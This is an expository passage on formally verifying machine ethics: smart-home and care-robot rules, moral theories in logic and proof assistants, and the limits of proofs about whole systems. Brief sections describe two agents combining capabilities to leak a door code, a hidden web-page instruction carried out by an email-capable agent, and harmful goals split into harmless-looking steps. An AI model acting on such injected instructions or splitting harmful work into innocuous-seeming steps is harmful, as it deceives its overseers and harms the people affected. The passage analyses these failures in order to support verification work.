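Dennis and Fisher attribute the refusal to the ban on bad means. People needed the lights to see, needed to see to leave, and needed to leave to be safe. The ban applies regardless of how large the harm and the benefit are, so the home would also have refused if safety had been assigned a value of a million.

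The model as printed breaks two further conditions, because it lists the lights as intended and does not list safety. It would even forbid an evacuation in daylight, when no lights are needed, because the only intended consequence would then be that people leave, which has a utility of 0. These problems may come from simplifying the example for print. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), explain that users found it hard to list the goals of each action. Users of Juno therefore list only the goals of the whole system, such as safety, and Juno treats one of these as the goal of any action that causes it. They describe this for a different moral theory, but if intentions work the same way here, safety is intended and the lights are not. The model then breaks only the ban on bad means, as Dennis and Fisher say.

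### Moving the cost

Juno's four developers could not agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights then have a utility of 0, and the electricity they use has a utility of −1. Nobody's safety depends on the electricity being used, so its use is now a side effect rather than a means. One of the models in the 2021 paper already assigns the negative utility to electricity in this way. With safety as the intended consequence, all five conditions now hold, and the home carries out the evacuation.

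The total harm is the same as before, so the verdict depends on which effect someone assigns the −1 to. An example from Lindner and colleagues has the same weakness. A care robot tells an elderly man, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5, and HERA forbids the lie because the false belief motivates him to exercise. If the programmer had assigned the −1 to a loss of trust that follows from the lie, the same conditions would permit it.

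HERA does permit throwing a man into the sea when an overloaded boat is about to sink and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest one overboard. The boat floats because it has lost his weight, so his death is not a means to saving the others. His death also doesn't count against the action, because he would have drowned anyway, so the action doesn't cause it. Some people would defend that choice, but fewer would defend a set of rules that permits it and forbids the lie. A proof that HERA applies its definitions correctly would show that both verdicts follow from those definitions.

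### Why approval of the rules is not enough

One response to moral disagreement is for designers to write down the values and their order of priority, and have the people affected approve them. On this view, the system is then "correct by construction" and needs no further verification.

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home example to refute this view. Each line of the model looks like common sense, and a resident might well approve all of them: lights use electricity, people need to see to get out, and safety matters far more than the bill. The refusal to evacuate appears only when someone works out what these lines imply together with the five conditions. Dennis and Fisher say they had not fully grasped those conditions themselves, even though they had built the program. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often stakeholders miss such problems.

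More careful consultation would help, but they point out that it isn't always possible. A system may learn its users' priorities over time, in which case nobody has yet approved the rules it will follow next year. They suggest that if the system stores what it learns as explicit rules, it could check each new set against standard scenarios while it runs, and warn people when a user's preferences conflict with those scenarios.

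### Correct procedure and correct scenarios

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth proving into two classes. The first concerns whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always selects the least unethical option under that theory. Such a proof would not have revealed the problem with the smart home, because the theory required the refusal. The second concerns whether the rules give the right answer in chosen scenarios. In the emergency landing, for example, the aircraft should use a road only if no empty field is available. They compare the first class to verification and the second to validation, since a scenario check compares the rules with what people want.

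Scenarios can be quite general. In the 2021 paper, Dennis and colleagues checked this formula on two versions of Juno, where B again marks a belief and D marks an action that the agent has attempted:

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

The model checker tested whether the agent eventually attempts an evacuation whenever it believes there is a fire. It tried every combination and sequence of circumstances in the model, such as day, night, fire and a parent wrapping presents. The property held for a utilitarian version of the agent, which chooses the action with the highest total utility, and for a version based on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means.

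A check like this covers every situation in the model but tests only one thing about each. To see how much that leaves open, suppose a small home registers three yes-or-no facts: whether there is a fire, whether it is daylight and whether the children are noisy. That makes eight situations, and with four options in each (lights, evacuation, both or neither), there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible ways to behave.

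In the four situations with a fire, the formula allows only the two options that include an evacuation attempt, which leaves 2⁴ × 4⁴ = 4,096 ways to behave. Some leave the lights off at night, so that nobody finds the door. Others evacuate the house every day, whether or not there is a fire. Requiring the home to also switch on the lights if the fire is at night reduces the number to 1,024. Further requirements would reduce it more, but a list that left only one possibility would amount to writing down the right option for every situation by hand, and the home would then not need ethical rules. Scenario checks therefore sample the consequences of the rules.

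A program that follows Kant's principle could evacuate a house needlessly, because the principle only rules out actions. Dennis and colleagues report that on a quiet evening their Kantian program had no basis for ranking switching on the lights above evacuating the house. They added a utilitarian calculation to choose among the actions the principle allowed.

A scenario is also a useful test only if people agree on the answer. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, observes that researchers tend to validate their programs with dilemmas because careful experiments are expensive. But people disagree about dilemmas. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one other person. People do not generally agree on many versions of this problem, and small changes in the description change their judgements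 considerably.

Moral theories disagree about much smaller matters too. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a home shortly before Christmas. The home can turn on a video game, which would keep a child quiet but is bad for the child, and it can remind the mother that she has presents to wrap. The utilitarian choice is to turn on the game without reminding her, because she will then watch her favourite programme, which has a higher utility than wrapping. The Kantian choice is to turn on the game and remind her, because the child then benefits from what the game makes possible. The doctrine of double effect requires the home to do nothing, because both other choices use a bad effect to get a good one. A proof can confirm that each answer follows from its theory without giving a reason to prefer one.

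One way to judge whether the rules are right is to ask an expert. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) reports that Anderson and colleagues advocate an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its choices match those an ethicist would make in the same dilemmas. This measures agreement with that ethicist, so a utilitarian and a Kantian would pass different machines.

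Some requirements are less controversial. Dennis's earlier slides include a group of "sanity checking" properties, which cover legal constraints and safety concerns that override other considerations. Evacuating during a fire belongs in this group, because hardly any moral theory opposes it. These checks can rule out rules that almost everyone would reject, but they don't show which of the remaining rules are right.

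### Finding faults in a set of rules

A solver can also find faults that depend less on anyone's moral views. Suppose a care home gives its electronic locks three rules:

1. If there is a fire, every bedroom door is unlocked.
2. If a resident has asked for privacy, her door is locked.
3. If there is a fire and a carer is in the corridor, every bedroom door is unlocked.

To find contradictions, the solver looks for a situation in which no setting of the locks satisfies all three rules. It finds that this happens if there is a fire while a resident has asked for privacy. Checking only whether the rules can all be true together would miss this conflict, because they are all true when there is no fire and no request.

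To find redundancies, the solver looks for a situation that satisfies the other rules but breaks the one being tested. No such situation exists for rule 3, because any fire that triggers it also triggers rule 1. Deleting rule 3 would change nothing, but whoever wrote it presumably had a reason. They may have meant a different rule, that the doors should unlock only if a carer is there to guide people out.

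To check for unwanted consequences, somebody first has to describe an outcome they fear, such as a resident lying injured behind a locked door. The solver then searches for a situation that contains this outcome and breaks no rule. It finds one easily, since a resident who asked for privacy may fall when there is no fire.

Calinescu and colleagues wrote SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules for the ALMI home robot. The rules include deadlines, so a checker also has to consider the order and timing of events. The conflict between ALMI's fall rule and its smoke rule, for example, depends on how soon the alarm follows the fall.

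Terrible rules can pass all these checks. "Always obey the owner", for example, contains no contradiction or redundancy. A contradiction proves that something in the rules has to change, but not which part. In the care home, giving fire priority over privacy seems obvious, but the residents should decide whether privacy should also give way to a suspected fall.

T. V. Priya and Shrisha Rao apply this kind of reasoning to existing systems in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (2025). They combine the operator for obligation with operators for time, so a formula can state what a system ought always to do. Such a formula might be □(similar(x, y) → O(same score for x and y)), which means that the system ought always to give similar people the same score. They wrote fairness and explainability requirements and used an automatic theorem prover to test two systems against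 them. One was COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the other predicted whether to approve loans. Both failed some of the fairness and non-discrimination requirements.

This result is useful to anyone who accepts the requirements, but the prover cannot show that the requirements are right. A classifier usually cannot equalise every error rate between groups, so a different choice of fairness formula might reverse the conclusion. The proof also depends on what people tell the prover about the system's behaviour. If the records behind those statements are incomplete, the conclusion may be wrong even though every step is valid.

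### Combining moral theories

Designers who can't decide between moral theories might let several of them contribute to each decision. One proposal, maximising expected choiceworthiness, gives each theory a credence, which is the probability that it is correct. If theory i has credence pᵢ and gives action a the score vᵢ(a), the value of the action is:

V(a) = p₁v₁(a) + p₂v₂(a) + …

Suppose the designers have 99% credence in a theory that gives telling the truth a score of 1 and lying 0, and 1% credence in a theory that gives telling the truth 0 and lying 1,000. The expected score is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for telling the truth and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for lying. The machine therefore lies, although its designers are almost certain that it should not.

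Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Dennis mentions it in her 2025 slides as a further property one could check. She cites *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* by Szabo and colleagues, which defines fanaticism mathematically and offers alternative methods that avoid it. One method chooses the action with the highest median score, weighted by credence. In the example, the median is 1 for the truth and 0 for the lie, so the machine tells the truth. Another method discards the most extreme scores before averaging.

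A theorem of this kind covers every possible set of scores, so designers learn more from it than from any list of scenarios. But avoiding fanaticism has a drawback. Suppose a theory with 51% credence gives an action a score of 1, a theory with 49% credence gives it −1,000 because it would be a catastrophe, and both give doing nothing a score of 0. The action's median score is 1, so the machine goes ahead despite an almost even chance that it is doing something terrible. If it had used expected value, it would have done nothing, because the action's expected value is 0.51 − 490 = −489.49. Mathematics can show that the median ignores small credences in enormous stakes and that expected value may be dominated by them, but people still have to decide which is worse.

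### Moral theories in proof assistants

Some philosophers have tried to derive moral rules from premises that everyone must accept. If one succeeded, a proof would do more than compare rules with people's opinions. Proof assistants can check whether the derivations are valid.

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, made one of the best-known attempts at such a proof. He argues that any agent who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. The agent must therefore regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, since it cannot pursue any purpose without them. Gewirth argues that it must then claim a right to both. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes, so it would contradict itself if it denied the same right to other such agents. Gewirth concludes that everyone ought to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own.

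David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded this argument in Isabelle in 2018. Isabelle confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises as they wrote them, but it does not check whether a real agent has to accept those premises. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, objected to the step from needing something to having a right to it. A formal version has to include whatever justifies that step, either as a premise or as part of the definition of a right. Somebody who agrees with MacIntyre can reject that premise or definition and still accept that the proof is valid.

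Kant's ethics raises more questions about the formalization itself. Kant held that one should act only on a principle that one could at the same time will as a universal law. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns this test into a logic. In his main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan with a false promise to repay. The logic replaces the particular people with variables, which gives this universal law:

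∀a (Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → ∃b Does(a, falsePromise(b)))

If everyone who wanted money for travel made a false promise to somebody, Jan would not believe Karli's promise, and Karli would not get the money. Her plan is impermissible because it would fail if everybody followed it.

Olson writes that the logic needs no built-in moral intuitions, provided it has enough factual background knowledge. The proof in the example relies on the premise that people stop believing promises once everyone in need of money makes false ones. If enough lenders remained gullible, the false promise would still work, and this proof that it is wrong would fail. Critics may doubt that the wrongness of cheating Jan depends on how gullible other people are.

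The result also depends on what Kant meant. Philosophers disagree about what it is for a universal law to involve a contradiction, and Olson describes three readings:

- On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable. There could be no false promises in a world where the practice of promising had collapsed.
- On the teleological reading, the action conflicts with purposes that rational agents naturally have, such as happiness.
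- On the practical reading, the action no longer achieves its purpose.

The choice of reading matters for a case like murder for money. People can conceive of a world full of murderers, so the logical reading yields no contradiction unless another kind of contradiction is added. The practical reading rules murder out, because others would murder the murderer for the same money. Olson chooses the practical reading, partly because it handles violent actions without such additions. This reason is sensible, but it means that a prior judgement about murder helped to select the definition. That judgement does not appear in the logic that derives the verdict.

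Another of Olson's rules is that anybody who wills something also wills everything it entails. This conflicts with double effect, at least if willing is the same as intending. During a fire at night, people can be safe only if the lights use electricity, so an agent that wills their safety would also will the use of electricity. The smart home would again intend something bad, so moving the cost would not have helped. Double effect depends on distinguishing what an agent intends from what it merely foresees, and Olson's rule removes that distinction, but proofs in either logic can be flawless.

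Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) had already formalized the same Kantian principle in Isabelle. Singh tested her version by checking whether it had the properties that philosophers expect of Kantian ethics. Tests like these are evidence that a formalization is faithful, but like scenario checks, they cover only some of its consequences.

Even the principle of double effect has no single formal version. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) presents several, of increasing strength. The version that Dennis and Fisher print also differs from Lindner and colleagues' version, although the two are described in nearly the same words. Suppose the smart home switches on a light on a sunny day when there is no fire. Lindner and colleagues count only the consequences that an action causes, so the balance is −1 and the action fails. Dennis and Fisher's formula adds up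 everything that is true afterwards, including the residents' safety, which the light did not cause. The balance is therefore 10 − 1 = 9, and the action passes this condition.

### Disagreement that people can inspect

Defenders of formalization can accept all these limits and reply that a moral theory in ordinary prose has the same gaps, which are harder to notice. Someone reading the principle of double effect in English could easily miss that it leaves open whether to count good things that would have happened anyway. Anyone who writes the principle as a formula has to settle that question, and readers can then object to the choice.

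The smart home example supports this reply. Dennis and Fisher now favour a specific remedy, moving the cost in the model from the lights to the electricity, and anyone can make that change and see what follows. Lindner and colleagues use moral disagreement by giving their robot several moral theories. An action that all of them permit is more likely to be acceptable to more people. If the theories conflict, the robot can hesitate and ask a person.

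The reply is a convincing defence of writing rules formally, but it helps less in deciding which rules to adopt, since the developers of Juno had written the model out formally and still could not agree on a satisfactory fix. Inspecting the rules also takes skill. A resident who can't read the formulas has to rely on a translation into ordinary language, and the lines of the smart-home model seemed harmless enough when translated.

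Outsiders also have little basis for comparing systems, because the field still has no agreed benchmarks and each team tends to choose its own cases. Examples in Dennis's 2025 slides include trolley problems, a care robot whose patient may not comply, and agents that share a limited resource. She proposes that the field agree on a common set of cases and suggests categories, including choices between people, animals and property; trade-offs between values; justified rule-breaking; and privacy.

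Teams that verify neural networks can compare results on shared questions, because they can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A benchmark for ethical reasoning would first need people to agree on the right answers. The easiest cases to include would be those like the fire, where almost everyone already agrees, but a program could pass all of them without showing how it would handle a case that divides people.

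## Does a property proved of one component hold for the whole system?

People can get hurt even when an ethical component applies sensible rules correctly, because the component controls only part of what happens. For example, the 2015 study by Dennis and colleagues verified a robot's ethical component first in a small simulated world with two people and a hole in the ground, and then by itself.

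### Two humans and a hole

The component is a consequence engine, a program that simulates each action the robot could take next and compares the predicted results. Winfield, Blum and Liu built one for small, fairly simple robots called e-pucks (*Towards an ethical robot*, 2014). One e-puck, the ethical robot, drove towards a target while avoiding a "hole" that existed only as a location in its program. Another e-puck stood in for a human. It had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it, but it steered away from obstacles, so the ethical robot could save it by getting in its way.

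If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot carries on towards its target. Otherwise it takes the action predicted to be least bad for the human, even if that means a collision. The team suggested scoring a safe result as 0, a collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10.

With one "human", the robot prevented the fall in every run. When the team added a second, the robot saved one of the two in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to a blog post about the experiments (Winfield, 2014). In the 14 failures, there was enough time to save one. Videos showed that the robot sometimes set off towards one "human", detected the other, changed course and reached neither in time. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between people, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule.

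### Verifying the engine alone and in a grid

Dennis and colleagues verified a new version of the program instead of the one that ran on the e-pucks, because the original was in Python and their model checker needed Java. The original scored each action by a weighted total of the robot's progress, the robot's safety and the humans' safety. The new version selects the actions that are least bad for humans and, among those, keeps the ones that are least bad for the robot.

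To check the engine alone, the team gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four results: a human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, a human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 yes-or-no facts and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and the model checker explored them all. The resulting theorems show that the engine always picks an action that is least bad by its own predictions. It selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for the other three, and it selects one that it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if every alternative would also do so or would harm a human.

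Before checking the engine alone, the team placed it in a 5 × 5 grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. When the engine allows several moves, the robot picks the one that ends nearest its target.

The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because one of them can. The team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that human 1 never falls in and human 2 falls in with probability 0.71875 (23/32).

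The robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until a human has moved, so on its first step the engine allows any safe square and the robot goes to the far corner, the nearest it can get to the target. The hole may then lie between the robot and human 2, so when human 2 is about to step into it, the robot cannot reach her in a straight line without falling in first. Every action on the list now ends with human 2 in the hole, and the engine selects one of them, which is consistent with its theorem.

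Dennis and colleagues did prove a more limited result about the humans. Whenever the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, she never falls into the hole. They note that they had no reason to expect this for both humans, since a robot that could reach either of two people in danger would have to leave one at risk. The theorem holds because the robot never faces that choice in this grid. Whenever both humans move towards the hole together, the hole blocks the robot's path to human 2.

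### Why the figures differ

| | Physical robots | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human saved | 19 of 33 runs (58%) | Always |
| Both saved | 3 of 33 runs (9%) | 28% |
| Neither saved | 14 of 33 runs (42%) | Never |

The physical "humans" drove steadily towards the hole, and small differences in their starting times and directions determined which of them the robot could reach. In the grid, each human moves at random times. The robot crosses the whole grid in a single step, so it cannot lose time by changing course halfway. The two programs also choose between actions differently.

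The grid figure is exact, but it describes a world of 25 squares. The physical figure comes from only 33 runs with real machines, so the long-run rate of saving at least one "human" could plausibly be anywhere between about 40% and 75%.

None of these results contradicts the theorem about the engine, which covers only how the engine chooses from a list of actions with predicted results. A robot that dithers could still satisfy the theorem. If saving either of two humans is equally good, the engine may favour one now and the other a moment later, and each choice would be least-bad.

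### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists have a standard method for carrying a property over from a part to the whole, called assume-guarantee reasoning:

1. If its surroundings satisfy H, the component guarantees G.
2. The surroundings satisfy H.
3. Therefore G holds when the component works in those surroundings.

In the grid, the theorem about safe paths has the form of step 1, where G means "a human in danger doesn't fall in" and H means "the robot has a safe path to her". H is often false for human 2, so G does not follow.

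The surroundings may include another machine whose proof assumes that this one behaves well. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and each has a proof that it eventually goes through if the other does. Both proofs are valid, but the robots can still wait forever. Such circular arguments are sound for safety properties, provided that each robot's good behaviour at one step depends only on what the other did at earlier steps, because then neither robot can be the first to break the rule.

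For an ethical component, the assumption H usually includes the claim that the information it receives is true. Suppose a model checker has proved that the home robot's ethical component sends help whenever the fall detector reports danger. To conclude that the robot sends help whenever a resident is in danger, we also need to know that the detector reports every danger. Nobody can prove this about a neural network for every image a camera might take, but people can measure how often the detector misses a danger.

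When assumptions can fail, assume-guarantee reasoning gives a probability instead of a certainty. The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, whether or not the failures are related. For example, the detector might miss 1% of falls, the emergency call might fail to connect 0.5% of the time, and the robot's battery might be flat 0.2% of the time. These add up to 1.7%, so a resident who falls gets help at least 98.3% of the time, provided nothing else can go wrong. The proof removes only the ethical component's own mistakes from this sum.

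### When 1% of dangers look safe

Suppose a company's robots meet 100,000 situations a year, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The detector labels 1% of the dangerous situations as safe and 2% of the safe ones as dangerous.

| | Labelled dangerous | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Really dangerous | 990 | 10 |
| Really safe | 1,980 | 97,020 |

The rules require the robot to enter the bedroom if the resident is in danger and otherwise to stay out unless she consents. The ethical component applies these rules correctly all year, but the robot sometimes misjudges whether the resident is in danger. As a result, it leaves an injured person on the floor in ten cases and walks in on somebody who is fine in 1,980.

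The assumption in the proof concerns only dangerous situations, so the relevant figure is the detector's miss rate. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This detector is right 98% of the time, but a useless one that labelled everything safe would be right 99% of the time and would miss all 1,000 dangers.

Checking again a minute later helps less than it would if the detector's errors were independent, because a resident who is hard to see after falling behind the bed is still hard to see a minute later. If the errors were independent, the second check would reduce the miss rate from 1% to 0.01%.

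Engineers can usually make a detector more sensitive, so that it misses fewer falls but raises more false alarms. This trades residents' safety against their privacy. The ethical component is meant to make such choices, but whoever sets the detector's sensitivity makes this one, and no theorem about the ethical component covers that setting. Drechsler and Plump's checker for ranked values likewise depends on correct labels.

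### Wrong predictions and short lists

A component that compares the consequences of actions also needs predictions. In their experiments with NAO robots, Bremner and colleagues predicted the movements of the "human" by assuming that she walks in a straight line to her goal, that her goal is always one of the objects in the arena, that she doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and that she stops if she comes within half a metre of the robot.

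The formulas that the team proved for Asimov's laws hold even if all four assumptions are false, because the model checker supplied arbitrary answers in place of predictions. But whether the robot protects anyone depends on those assumptions. A person who steps around the robot instead of stopping still reaches the danger. The robot also blocks people unnecessarily if they already know about the danger and would have stopped anyway.

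A small error in predicting a person's walking speed can make the robot too late to intercept her. Suppose she is two metres from the planned interception point and the robot predicts that she will walk at 0.5 metres per second. She should arrive in 4 seconds, and the robot needs 3.5. If she walks at 0.6 metres per second instead, she passes the point after 3.3 seconds. The tie-breaker that favours interception points where the robot can wait longest gives it some margin for such errors, but only if a point with a longer wait is available.

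Even when every prediction is right, the list of actions may contain no good option. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that an action, such as the move to the far corner of the grid, will lead to a position where every later choice is bad.

A proof that rules out dead ends must show that every state the robot may enter offers at least one acceptable action that leads only to other such states. Some of the proofs about learned controllers have this form, but such a proof requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. Dennis and colleagues checked the engine against all 65,536 combinations of results without needing to know which ones could really happen. That made the full check possible, but it also meant the check could not detect the dead end.

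### Agents that are safe only separately

Franco and Gershenson (2026) state in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents that can be proved safe individually may still behave unsafely as a group.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a deliberately minimal example with three capabilities, two of which together produce the third. For instance, one household agent knows the front door code but cannot contact anyone outside, while another can message strangers but doesn't know the code. Neither can leak the code alone, but they can leak it together if they can talk to each other.

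Checking each agent separately can miss a result that needs two capabilities at the same time, as in that rule. If every capability instead led to others by itself, so that knowing the code was enough to leak it, any route to the forbidden result would start from a single capability. One of the agents would have that capability and could follow the whole route alone, so separate checks would find every danger.

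The paper goes too far in concluding that validating components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee for the whole system, however carefully people design the components. The example shows only that the property "cannot leak the code alone" doesn't carry over to the pair. If a proof established that the agent with the code never tells it to anyone, including other agents, the pair would be safe. This is an assume-guarantee argument, and it works because the property covers what passes between the two agents. It is difficult in practice because somebody has to think of every harmful combination before writing the properties.

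*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces problems of this kind to earlier software engineering research on "feature interaction", in which features that work separately conflict when combined. For example, when a telephone line is busy, call waiting announces a new caller, while call forwarding sends the caller to another number. Each works alone, but a customer with both has two features that handle the same call in conflicting ways. For language-model agents, the paper's example is combining text from untrusted sources with powerful tools. An agent that only reads web pages can do little with a malicious instruction hidden in one, but an agent that can also send emails might carry it out.

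### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Every action a single agent takes can pass its ethical check while the sequence as a whole violates an ethical requirement. Stewart calls this "ethical non-closure" in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, a paper for the 2026 COINE workshop. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) mentions a similar case, drug synthesis, in which each step may be innocuous although the whole sequence is illegal.

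Stewart describes three ways this can happen. The harm may arrive later than the actions that cause it, as when a financial adviser recommends reasonable investments that together create an unacceptable risk. It may be spread over so many actions that none seems significant. Or a system may divide a harmful goal into harmless-looking subgoals, so nobody appears responsible for the result.

His main numerical example is a company that hires in three stages. At each stage, the pass rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. (Stewart gives the protected group's final pass rate as 51%, which falls just short of the requirement, so the table uses 51.2%.)

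| | Majority | Protected group | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass stage 1 | 900 (90%) | 720 (72%) | 0.80 |
| Pass stage 2 | 720 (80%) | 461 (64%) | 0.80 |
| Pass stage 3 | 461 (64%) | 236 (51.2%) | 0.80 |
| Hired, out of 1,000 | 461 | 236 | 0.51 |

Each stage meets the 80% standard, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Proving that each stage meets the standard therefore does not show that the company does.

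By the same arithmetic, if each of the three stages has to reach 93%, the overall ratio is at least 0.93³ = 0.804, so proofs about the separate stages would guarantee the result for the whole. Stewart's example shows that the overall standard is too weak to use at each stage, but a stricter standard for the stages works when people know how the stages combine. He argues that for many agentic systems people don't know this. For instance, whether a series of video recommendations radicalises somebody may depend on their order, and nobody has a formula for that.

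Stewart also lists conditions under which checking individual actions would be enough. One is that adding a permitted action to an acceptable sequence always produces another acceptable sequence. If the starting point is acceptable, every sequence of permitted actions is then acceptable too, by the same reasoning as in a deductive proof that no single step can break a property.

Whether small permitted changes can add up to a large one depends on how people write the rule. Suppose a home robot may lower the heating by up to 0.1 degrees a night to save energy, because nobody notices so small a change. After 50 nights, a bedroom that started at 20 °C could be at 15 °C without the robot ever breaking its rule, which limits only the size of each change. A better rule would limit the temperature itself. If the bedroom must never be colder than 18 °C, no number of permitted changes can make it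 colder than that.

Some harms can't be measured by a number, such as a temperature, that a rule can limit. Stewart offers a conceptual framework without proofs or experiments, and he calls his conditions heuristics. They are most useful as a list of places where an argument from individual actions to sequences of actions may fail. One is the system's memory, because an auditor who sees only the current action may not know what stored information led to it.

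### Why correctness depends on a model

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were bouncing off the rising moon. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

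Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, sees no reason to think that a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the false alarm. Programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model, which here might contain missiles, aircraft and radar echoes. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification. Because the proof relates two descriptions based on the same model, Smith would rather call it a proof of "relative consistency". A program can be proved correct and still raise a false alarm if the model leaves out the moon.

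How well the model fits the world is a separate question, and Smith writes that no theory exists to answer it. A model is useful because it leaves most things out, and even careful designers cannot always tell beforehand which omissions will matter. Bicycles, for example, often fail to trigger automatic traffic lights because they contain too little metal for the detectors under the road.

According to Smith, simulation doesn't solve the problem because a simulation also runs on a model. In the grid world, a robot crosses the grid in one step and cannot turn back halfway, so no amount of computation with that model could have shown the dithering that Winfield and colleagues saw in their arena. Proposals to verify AI systems against much more detailed world models also depend on how well those models fit the world.

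A poor model can cause ethical harm even when a system performs its task accurately. Stewart describes a healthcare algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that predicted patients' costs and used the predictions to choose who received extra care. The cost predictions were accurate, but costs were a poor measure of need, partly because past access to care was unequal. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Predicting health instead of costs would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A proof that the cost predictions were accurate would not have exposed this problem.

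Smith's argument applies to every proof about a physical system, but it doesn't weaken them all equally. He accepts that models fit some subjects, such as warehouse inventories and aircraft flight paths, much better than others, such as negotiations. He also thinks attempting a proof is useful because it forces people to state their model explicitly. They can then test its assumptions one at a time.

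### Testing and monitoring the assumptions

Smith regards trials in the real setting as indispensable and proof as added insurance at best. A proof covers every combination of inputs to the component, which no trial could do, so testers can focus the trials on the proof's assumptions.

Researchers can test the assumption that people stop when they come within half a metre of the robot by watching people approach it. If they watch 300 people and all of them stop, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such people would fail to stop (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The result applies only to people like those they watched, so a trial with the company's engineers would be weak evidence about residents with dementia.

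Rare dangers take longer to test. To show with the same confidence that the fall detector misses fewer than 1% of falls, researchers need about 300 falls without a miss. Observing that many would take 150 years with one resident who falls twice a year, or about eight weeks with a thousand homes with similar residents. The researchers would also need reports from carers or another source, because the robot's own records don't show the falls it missed.

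A runtime monitor can also check assumptions while the robot works. Bremner and colleagues' robot predicts the human's path about once a second, so a monitor could compare each prediction with where she goes. If she leaves the predicted path, the proof's assumptions no longer hold. The robot can then switch, if there is still time, to an action that depends less on predicting her path, such as shouting a warning. In a similar example from Smith, an industrial robot uses cameras or force sensors to check whether its arm has closed on the part it was reaching for.

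The monitor needs information that doesn't come from the component it is checking. If the only camera shows an empty floor, a monitor that uses the same camera will also report no fall. Adding a pressure mat beside the bed could help. If the camera misses 1% of falls, the mat misses 5% and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 0.05%. But their errors may well be related, since both could miss a resident who slides slowly out of bed under a blanket. At Thule, the assessors knew where Khrushchev was, and that information was completely independent of the radar.

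## What errors have been found in formally verified software?

Even when its assumptions about people and sensors hold, a proof can fail because of software. The verified program runs on a real computer alongside other programs, and people have to trust the tool that checked the proof. Several teams have searched verified software for errors, and they found them in four places:

- The specification leaves out something that matters.
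- The proof assumes something false.
- Neighbouring code that nobody verified contains the error.
- The error is in the trusted base, for example in the proof checker, the compiler or the runtime library (ready-made code that every program in a language uses).

### A verified compression program

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a new version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that, for all data d smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level ℓ:

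decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

In other words, compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. But the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. It also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it.

The computer scientist Kiran Gopinathan describes a test of the program in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't learn that the program was verified and give up early. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, used fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed. It found two faults in 105,823,818 runs over about 19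 hours.

One error was in Lean's runtime library. To store n bytes of data, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, including 24 for bookkeeping. Ordinary whole numbers on a 64-bit computer start again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, which overwrites whatever is stored next. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if the size of its contents is listed as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The error affected every version of Lean that existed at the time.

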